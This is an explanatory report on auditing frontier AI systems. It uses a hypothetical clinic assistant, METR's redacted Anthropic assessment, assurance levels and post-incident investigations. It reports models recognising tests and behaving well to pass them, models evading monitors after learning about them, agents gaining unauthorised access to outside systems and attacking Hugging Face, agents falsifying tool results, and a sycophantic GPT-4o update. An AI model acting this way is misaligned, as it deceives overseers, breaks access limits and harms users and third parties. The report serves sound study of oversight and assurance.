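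METR's statements about what it removed from its reports vary. For the GPT-5 evaluation, Sato listed three things that METR had removed: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. None of these removals had affected METR's conclusions or tone. For its report on four companies in early 2026, METR said that nothing it had redacted was important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise.

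A document without redactions can still leave out most of its evidence. In an updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. But the risk report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, which Anthropic had only summarised, so the details were left out rather than redacted.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

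The November 2026 assessment is a much harder case. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

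In its redaction summary, METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that the table and the notes in the text cover every redaction important to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

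When a report discloses redactions, readers can identify which parts of the argument they have to take on trust. For example, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the absence of observed bottlenecks as one of the central conclusions, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. An outsider knows that METR examined the question, but cannot check whether it overlooked a bottleneck or dismissed one too quickly.

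The evidence that remains public could support the view that progress has barely sped up or that its rate has nearly tripled. This evidence comes mainly from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

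Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, since METR did rely on the hidden evidence, but METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. The table describes what kind of evidence is missing, but not how strongly that evidence supports the conclusion. METR accepts that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

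### Anthropic's reason for the redactions

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is plausible, because details of how one company speeds up its research could help others do the same. But redaction conflicts with one of Cotra's reasons for publishing evidence, which is that companies learn about one another's safety practices mainly from public documents. Publishing how a company monitors its models could spread good practice, while publishing an estimate of which research methods work best could intensify the race that worries both Cotra and Anthropic. The argument for redaction is therefore stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others, and outsiders cannot check which kinds Anthropic removed.

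Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on AI research and development at the company. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make its work hard to verify, but described this as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

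Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason for withholding material from the public does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. This answers Anthropic's reason well, because a parliamentary committee does not develop AI models and could help a competitor only if the report leaked. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

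## Judging how much assurance the report supports

Suppose the invented clinic repairs its document retrieval and the auditor replays 3,750 new emergency messages. Clinicians reject every flag the grader raises, so the auditor reports no confirmed failures. Allowing for failures the grader missed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, which is just low enough to support the clinic's claim. The clinic's insurer must now decide whether to rely on this report of past tests when its concern is the patients who will write next month.

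### A safety case for the clinic assistant

A safety case states a claim, lists the evidence, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that AI auditors borrow this method from engineers who work on safety-critical systems.

The clinic's claim is that the repaired assistant fails to advise urgent care in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies. The evidence is the 3,750 replies, the clinicians' judgements and the grader's measured sensitivity of 80%. From these, the auditor calculated the upper bound of 0.1%. To extend that result to patients, the argument needs four assumptions:

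| Assumption | Evidence in the audit report | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The tests resemble real use | The messages came from the clinic's logs | Emergencies that the search of the logs did not find |
| The tested system is the one patients use | The hashes of the clinic's files matched, and the developer gave a version number for the model | Evidence that every patient reaches that version |
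| The grader is reliable | It caught 40 of 50 known failures | Its sensitivity to the kinds of failure that remain after the repair |
| The assistant behaves the same when tested | The auditor replayed real messages | Any measurement of test awareness |

The missing evidence could change the conclusion. Suppose the auditor found the test messages with a keyword search that misses 200 of the month's 2,000 emergencies. If the assistant failed in 1% of those 200 and in none of the others, it would miss two patients a month, enough to make the claim false. The clinic could look for such cases by checking what patients wrote to the assistant before going to an emergency department.

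The second assumption depends on the developer, which might send some messages to a cheaper model at busy times. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that routing rules can differ between users or times of day. If 5% of patients reached a model that missed 3% of emergencies, that model alone would miss three patients a month. The auditor could check for this by fingerprinting the model from ordinary patient accounts at different hours. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do.

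Even a developer can overstate what a test covered. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic amended it to clarify that red-teamers had tested one key component of the company's monitoring system rather than the full system. A safety case that relied on the original wording would have needed a further argument about the other components.

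The grader's sensitivity is also uncertain, because the auditor measured it on failures from before the repair, most of which involved antacids. If the repair worked, any remaining failures are probably of other kinds. If the grader caught only half of those, the upper bound would rise from 0.1% to 0.16%, or about three patients a month.

### When the model may recognise the test

The fourth assumption has already failed in a real pre-release audit. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0% in Anthropic's alignment tests, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a test-awareness direction from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Neither figure reliably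 estimates behaviour in real use. This steering only partly suppressed the awareness, and steering can itself cause misbehaviour.

A model's answers may also depend on who seems to be asking. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work for AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. This is another reason for the clinic's auditor to test from ordinary patient accounts.

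Experts disagree about how far real conversations can solve the problem. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it has not detected the audit. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples don't help auditors anticipate new problems. Both points apply to the clinic, so its auditor needs replayed messages and newly written tests.

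Publishing an audit's tests may weaken later tests. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* summarises research in which models trained on descriptions of evaluations scored as safer on benchmarks, and models trained on descriptions of reasoning monitors evaded those monitors. An auditor can reduce this risk by publishing the method and keeping the test messages private.

The insurer has to consider all four assumptions together. If it thought each was 90% likely to hold, independently of the others, the chance that all four held would be 66%. To be 95% sure of all four, it would need to be almost 99% sure of each. The 66% is the chance that the argument works rather than the chance that the claim is true, because the assistant might still meet the limit if an assumption failed.

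### Limited and reasonable assurance

Financial auditors distinguish two degrees of assurance. In a review, which gives limited assurance, an accountant mainly questions managers and checks whether the figures are plausible. The accountant then reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. In a full audit, which gives reasonable assurance, the auditor also tests the records directly, for example by confirming balances with the bank, and gives an opinion that the accounts are fairly presented. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, because auditors check samples and can miss a carefully hidden fraud.

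For the hypothetical clinic, a limited-assurance conclusion might read, "In three weeks of testing, we found nothing to suggest that the assistant misses 1 in 1,000 emergencies or more." A reasonable-assurance conclusion would read, "In our opinion, the assistant misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies." The clean retest supports the first conclusion. The second relies on all four assumptions, so the auditor would need most of the missing evidence before using it.

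Conclusions about AI models often resemble limited assurance. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its evaluations, reports that in July 2026 Apollo "did not find evidence" that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. This does not establish that the risk was low, because Apollo reported only an absence of evidence and did not state in this conclusion how risky the comparison models were.

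The degree of assurance is how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, whether or not it is favourable. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The clinic's first audit comes close to this. Clinicians confirmed 12 failures in 3,000 emergencies, so the grader's false alarms did not affect the result. If the assistant had recognised the tests, it would probably have done better in them than with patients. The auditor could therefore be more confident that the original assistant broke the limit than that the repaired one meets it.

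### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the leading AI developers. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust. The paper's cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | What it requires | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks with one system, including its chain of thought and the option to switch off filters, plus some internal information | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
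| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with output probabilities, samples of logs, internal safety documents and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring, white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | The company has not concealed any training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
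| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks that assume the company may be cheating, including hardware tests and unannounced inspections by several teams | The company has kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new methods of evasion, or chips compromised before delivery | Several million dollars a year |

The first two levels can expose errors and carelessness but are less likely to expose deliberate deception. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor bases conclusions on direct evidence and verifies that the tested systems are the ones in use, which is the second assumption in the clinic's safety case. AAL-4 is meant for purposes such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

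*Frontier AI Auditing* described AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice at the time, but acknowledged that some other industries would not count such work as an audit. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, compares AAL-1 to the outside testing that companies already commission.

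Since then, a few projects have moved towards AAL-2. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic and Apollo Research's four-month pilot at OpenAI involve the kind of time and internal evidence that AAL-2 requires. But each project covers selected questions, while an AAL-2 audit also examines the company's practices more broadly. AAL-2 requires accredited auditors too, and accreditation is difficult because, as Krywko reports, no standard defines a rigorous audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible when it appeared, but suggested that heavy investment might make both possible in 2027.

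Few clinics could afford even the first level. The invented clinic's insurer can still apply the idea behind the scale by asking what the auditor accepted on trust. The auditor checked the clinic's files and logs directly but took the developer's word for the model version. A single grade for the whole report would hide this difference. Insurers may have the influence to demand such details. *Frontier AI Auditing*'s lead author, Miles Brundage, told Kahn that insurers were moving quickly and might make audits a condition of cover.

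### A case against scheming

A safety case is much harder to make when the model might be hiding the relevant behaviour. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming*, which introduces the paper, calls the paper a small step and acknowledges that it lacks crucial details a strong case would need.

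In 2024, Apollo Research showed that some leading models could scheme in controlled settings. This made it harder to argue that leading models are incapable of scheming, which would be the simplest argument. Apollo's four claims for a case against scheming, which cover training, testing, internal use and monitoring, therefore concern what models tend to do and whether anyone would notice.

These claims rest on the same kinds of assumption as the clinic's, but the assumptions are harder to support. A developer may have no confirmed case of scheming to replay. A scheming model might also look for actions that its monitor would miss, whereas the clinic's grader misses some failures by accident. Test awareness could also undermine the claim that strong tests found no propensity for subversion, because a scheming model would have a reason to behave well whenever it recognised a test.

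It is becoming harder to support the claim that a monitor would detect subversive reasoning by reading only what the model writes. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes tools for monitoring activations more urgent. If such a tool finds nothing suspicious, the assurance this provides depends on how often the tool would have found a real flaw.

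### What a clean interpretability result is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw. An interpretability tool detects half of such flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models. These numbers are illustrative. Among 1,000 such models, the expected results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Sound models | 90 | 810 | 900 |
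| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 860 models with a clean result, 50 are flawed, so a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 5.8%. An alarm is more informative, because it raises the chance to 50 in 140, or 36%.

In general, if *p* is the chance of a flaw before the test, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate, the chance of a flaw after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [ *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) ]

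With *p* and *f* both at 10%, the result depends on the detection rate as follows:

| Detection rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 75% | 3.0% |
| 92% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

A tool must detect about 92% of flaws for a clean result to lower the chance of a flaw to 1%. Reducing false alarms makes little difference. Even with no false alarms, a tool that detected half of all flaws would leave a 5.3% chance. At a detection rate of 10%, a clean result is worthless because flawed and sound models pass equally often.

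Using several tools helps if they miss different flaws. If four independent tools, each with a 50% detection rate, all found nothing, the chance that the model is flawed would fall to about 1%. However, at least one of the four would raise a false alarm on 34% of sound models. Tools that read the same activations may also miss the same flaws. If the four always gave the same answer, the last three would add nothing. An auditor who has used one interpretability tool may therefore learn more from a behavioural test than from a second interpretability tool.

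The greatest uncertainty is the detection rate, because researchers have measured it only for flaws that they planted, as in AuditBench. Nanda and colleagues value planted flaws because they give researchers a known truth to test against. But in CHIVE, three interpretability tools failed to help predict what caused naturally occurring mistakes, which is a reason to doubt that the measured rates apply to natural flaws. If an auditor thinks a tool is equally likely to detect 50% or 10% of natural flaws, the average detection rate is 30%, and a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to only 8%.

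The starting estimate is also a matter of judgement. With the original tool, a clean result would lower an estimate of 50% to 36%, and an estimate of 1% to 0.6%. An auditor who reports a clean result should therefore give the measured detection and false alarm rates, and describe the flaws used to measure them, so that readers can apply their own starting estimates.

### Can interpretability rule out deception?

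In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding problems in models, such as deception, power-seeking and weaknesses in their safeguards. He argues that behaviour is unreliable evidence about deceit, and compares relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct the problems they found and scan it again, much as a doctor uses MRI before and after treatment. Amodei expects such scans to become a key part of testing the most capable models.

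In April 2025, Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. Anthropic also set a nearer goal for 2027, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". If "most" means slightly more than half, a tool that met this goal would still leave about a 6% chance of a flaw in the example. The brain scan would have to do much better. Amodei acknowledged that much work remained, since researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

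Nanda and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, are much less hopeful about a complete account of a model's workings. They give several reasons:

- Models spread concepts across many neurons and layers.
- Feature dictionaries rebuild activations with significant errors that show no sign of disappearing.
- When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts may compensate, which obscures what the first part did.
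- Agents that use tools over many steps are harder still to trace.

The team does not rule out success with more time and investment, but it has moved to problems where partial understanding is enough. In his introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda, Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

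These limitations matter most when an auditor wants to show that something is absent. If a tool suggests that a model is deceiving its users, the auditor can test this with steering or new prompts. But if the tool finds nothing, the auditor has to show that the tool would have found deception anywhere in the model, including in the parts it reconstructs poorly. Nanda and colleagues' favourite example, the steering of Sonnet 4.5, involved the easier task of showing that a problem was present. It used a direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it didn't prove that there were no other problems.

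For an auditor working now, the sceptics have the stronger case. A clean scan cannot support a confident claim without a demonstrated detection rate near 92% for natural hidden flaws, and nobody has demonstrated one. Amodei could still be right about the longer term, since the bet runs to 2030 at the earliest and tools may improve in ways that Nanda's team doesn't foresee.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had also moved away from trying to understand models' mechanisms fully and towards safety research that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now uses production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This role is more modest than the one proposed for the brain scan, though it doesn't rule out reaching the 2027 goal by other methods.

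*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes a simpler kind of monitor, activation probes, in use at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's probes are for detecting help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, and Google DeepMind's are for detecting help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind found that existing techniques for getting round safeguards still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method it tried. Both sets of probes target misuse by people, so their performance is not evidence that a probe would catch a scheming model.

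A monitor can be worth running even if its detection rate is too low for a clean audit result to be strong evidence. If the invented clinic's repaired assistant missed two emergencies a month, a monitor that caught half of them would reduce the number missed to one, provided a nurse responded in time. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the monitor would also send the nurse about 2,000 ordinary conversations a month. The clinic would need the developer to run the monitor.

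## Keeping the conclusion valid after release

The hypothetical clinic's retest supports a conclusion about only one configuration of its assistant, and the clinic will probably change that configuration within months. A change would not make the conclusion about the old configuration false, but it could leave the insurer relying on tests of an assistant that patients no longer use.

### Which changes call for a retest

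An old result carries over to a changed system only if the auditor has good reason to think that the change cannot affect the behaviour tested. For the clinic's limit on missed emergencies, the rules might be:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model version or sampling settings | Everything, including false alarms, each language and the grader's sensitivity |
| Edited system prompt | All 3,750 emergency messages and the test for false alarms |
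| New or edited leaflets | Every message for which retrieval now supplies different passages, plus new messages on the leaflet's subject |
| New tool, or memory of earlier conversations | Everything, plus new tests of what the tool can do or what the memory adds |
| New filter rules | The stored replies, which the auditor can pass through the new filter without running the model |
| Different users | The new group on its own, against the same limit |

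A new model version needs the widest retest because it can improve in one situation and not in another. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Its researchers replayed key moments from the transcripts and let newer models choose the next action. Claude Opus 5 declined to go ahead in every rerun of one transcript and in almost none of another, so an auditor who had tested only the first transcript would have cleared the model.

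The length of a prompt edit is a poor predictor of its effect. In other reruns, Claude Opus 4.7 interacted with a real company's system 69% of the time. The rate was 67% when the researchers inserted a record proving that the company was real, and 23% when they inserted a notice that access was not permitted. The clinic should therefore replay all its emergency messages even after a one-line edit. This takes little work, since a grader with a 1% false alarm rate would give clinicians about 38 replies to read. But if the clinic keeps adjusting the prompt until those messages pass, the 0.1% bound no longer applies. The clinic would then need fresh messages to test the final prompt, and collecting them would take about two months.

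When only the leaflets change, the retest can be smaller. If retrieval supplies the same passages for a message as before, the model receives the same input, and the old result is still valid. If a new leaflet changes the passages for 200 of the 3,750 messages, only those 200 need new replies.

A new tool can affect any reply, because its description is part of the model's input in every conversation. The auditor should also test what the tool can reach. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the model had no internet access according to its prompt, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

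A change in users alters no file, so comparing hashes won't reveal it. For example, parents might start asking the clinic's assistant about their babies. As with Spanish speakers, the assistant could perform poorly for these parents while its overall failure rate stays within the limit. The clinic can look for such shifts by regularly comparing the mix of patients and topics in its logs with the mix in its tests.

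### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Testing each change separately is not enough if the clinic releases several together. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

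The update combined changes to the use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI had several chances to notice before release:

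| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers said that the model "felt" slightly off |
| Release test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI overruled the testers because the users' response was positive, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak check on this fault because OpenAI measures approval in its trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to win. The clinic would make the same mistake if it judged a new version by patients' ratings, since many patients would rather read "it's probably indigestion" than advice to call an ambulance.

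The testers' doubts were too vague to give a failure rate, and a company that stopped every update on such grounds would release very little. OpenAI could still have tested for the problem, for example by checking whether the model's answers changed when users stated an opinion. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over worrying behaviour even when the measurements look good.

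OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and edited the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users could therefore have used three configurations in under a week: the update, the update with an edited prompt, and the older model. A hurried prompt edit creates another version to test, so the clinic should keep its last audited configuration ready to run. If it restores that configuration exactly, the evidence behind the audit's conclusion applies again.

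OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so it did not actively announce it, and its release notes gave too little detail about the changes. The company had also not fully recognised how many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. An auditor who waited for an announcement before retesting would have missed both the update and the change in how people used ChatGPT.

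### What monthly sampling can establish

To catch unannounced changes, the hypothetical clinic can have clinicians review a random sample of real emergency conversations. Suppose they read 300 a month and find no failures. By the 3/*n* rule, the 95% upper bound on that month's failure rate is 1%, or 20 patients. Matching the original bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 conversations without a failure, or ten months of review during which nothing changes. If the clinic edits the prompt after six months, the remaining four provide only 1,200 conversations and a bound of 0.25%. Pooling all ten months would assume that the edit did not affect the failure rate, which the clinic needs to check.

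Sampling is better at revealing a large deterioration. The chance that 300 reviews include at least one failure rises quickly with the true failure rate:

| True failure rate | Patients missed a month | Chance of finding a failure that month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 26% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 78% |
| 1% | 20 | 95% |
| 3% | 60 | Over 99.9% |

The clinic needs to decide in advance how to respond to a failure. An assistant that misses one patient a month is within the limit, but over a year the reviewers would have an 83% chance of finding at least one failure. After a single failure, the clinic should therefore look for the cause and replay the emergency messages. Two failures in the same month are more serious, because an assistant exactly at the limit would produce them less than 4% of the time. In that case, the clinic should stop making the claim until a full retest supports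 it.

At two minutes each, 300 reviews take ten hours a month. Reviewing all 2,000 emergencies would take 67 hours, but the clinic could then count the month's failures instead of estimating a bound. A monitor that reads the model's activations could flag extra conversations for review, but such monitors are not reliable enough to replace the random sample. After a known change, replaying stored messages is much faster than waiting for new conversations, so the clinic needs replay as well as the monthly sample.

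### Finding and protecting the records

After an incident, an auditor has to explain a particular failure, often with whatever records survive. Anthropic could examine its own models in detail, but investigators at OpenAI had less to work with, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying an incident in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

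Both teams began with incomplete records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents, but the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. The Office of Rep. Casar, in the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic to ask which period, models and types of test the first search had covered. Every incident report should include these details, because a count of incidents means little without them.

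METR started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 from a broader search, including some of the original ones, and METR revised its report significantly. To estimate what was still missing, the investigators randomly selected 100 messages that the agents had sent one another and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timing.

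Complete records can still be wrong. METR estimates that agents had falsified tool results in over 7% of the transcripts. The cases it found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. An operator can reduce this risk by copying logs, as the system writes them, to storage that the system cannot alter. There was also so much text that METR had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident that it would have detected a lie. Investigators who have a choice should use an unrelated model.

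A model's written reasoning can mislead even an honest reader. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on a transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read this reasoning and about 50% when it could not. But in another incident, the monitor flagged the harm only because the model had written about it. Investigators should therefore examine the actions both with the reasoning and without it.

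### Running the model again

In July 2026, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that their targets were simulated. In September it acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuing a task.

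Much of the evidence for the new diagnosis came from running the models again. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems, whereas the original model had clearly recognised such evidence at only 1% of its actions. Reruns also undermined a reassuring finding about an internal research model, which had stopped its attack after recognising a real company. When the researchers restarted it from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. A transcript records only one of several possible outcomes, so it cannot show whether a model stopped out of caution or by chance.

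Reruns are also limited because they start partway through a transcript, so a model may simply continue the misbehaviour already in it. A model's answers to questions also depend on the wording. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note.

Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity. Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulation at 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), a natural language autoencoder produced text suggesting that the environment was real, although the model had expressed no doubt about the simulation in nearby text. A second tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. By this measure, signs of words such as "perhaps" were slightly more common where the model called its environment simulated (11.6% of tokens) than in a control (8.2%).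 Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, but they support the new diagnosis.

The investigators at OpenAI could do none of this with the main model involved, a research model not intended for release. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and closed it to researchers. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that METR's 91 pages never mention activations or interpretability, and argues that the model looked unreadable because nobody read it. Locking away a model that has attacked another company is a reasonable precaution, but Anthropic's experience suggests that being unable to rerun the model was a greater loss than having no internal readings. METR's agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and METR could not have tested this directly without the model.

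For the invented clinic, suppose a patient complains in June about antacid advice from March, and the developer has since retired that model version. The auditor can read in the log that retrieval supplied the heartburn leaflet, but cannot test whether the model would have advised an ambulance with a different one. The clinic and its developer should agree in advance to keep:

| What to keep | Who keeps it | What an investigator can do with it |
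|---|---|---|
| Full conversations, with retrieved passages, blocked replies and the time of each step | Clinic | Reconstruct what happened |
| Every past prompt, leaflet set and filter version | Clinic | Rebuild the assistant as it was |
| Raw reasoning, if the model wrote any | Developer | Compare stated reasons with actions |
| The retired model, in a form that still runs | Developer | Change one factor and run it again |
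| Training records | Developer | Look for the origin of the behaviour |

A developer that keeps the weights and the exact text doesn't need to store every activation, because it can compute them again when an investigator needs them. For a model with 60 layers and 8,000 numbers per activation, storing the activations for a single 300-token reply would take about 288 megabytes at two bytes per number. One such reply in each of the clinic's 200,000 monthly conversations would take nearly 58 terabytes. The conversations are health records, so the clinic should delete them after a fixed period unless an incident requires it to keep them longer.

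Investigators need access for long enough to use this material. Anthropic has agreed to give METR an initial eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's incidents. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred and to staff who are allowed to share confidential information. Evaluators who already work inside a company, as METR's did at Anthropic in October 2026, could also ask for records before anyone deletes them.

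Even with all this evidence, an investigation may not find the cause of a fault. Anthropic searched its training data but could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning. It could still improve its tests, which had never combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. In a new test of this kind, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates don't predict how often the models would act this way in use, because the automated auditor was trying to provoke the behaviour. The clinic should likewise add the patient's message and variations of it to its tests, but exclude them when calculating the failure rate.
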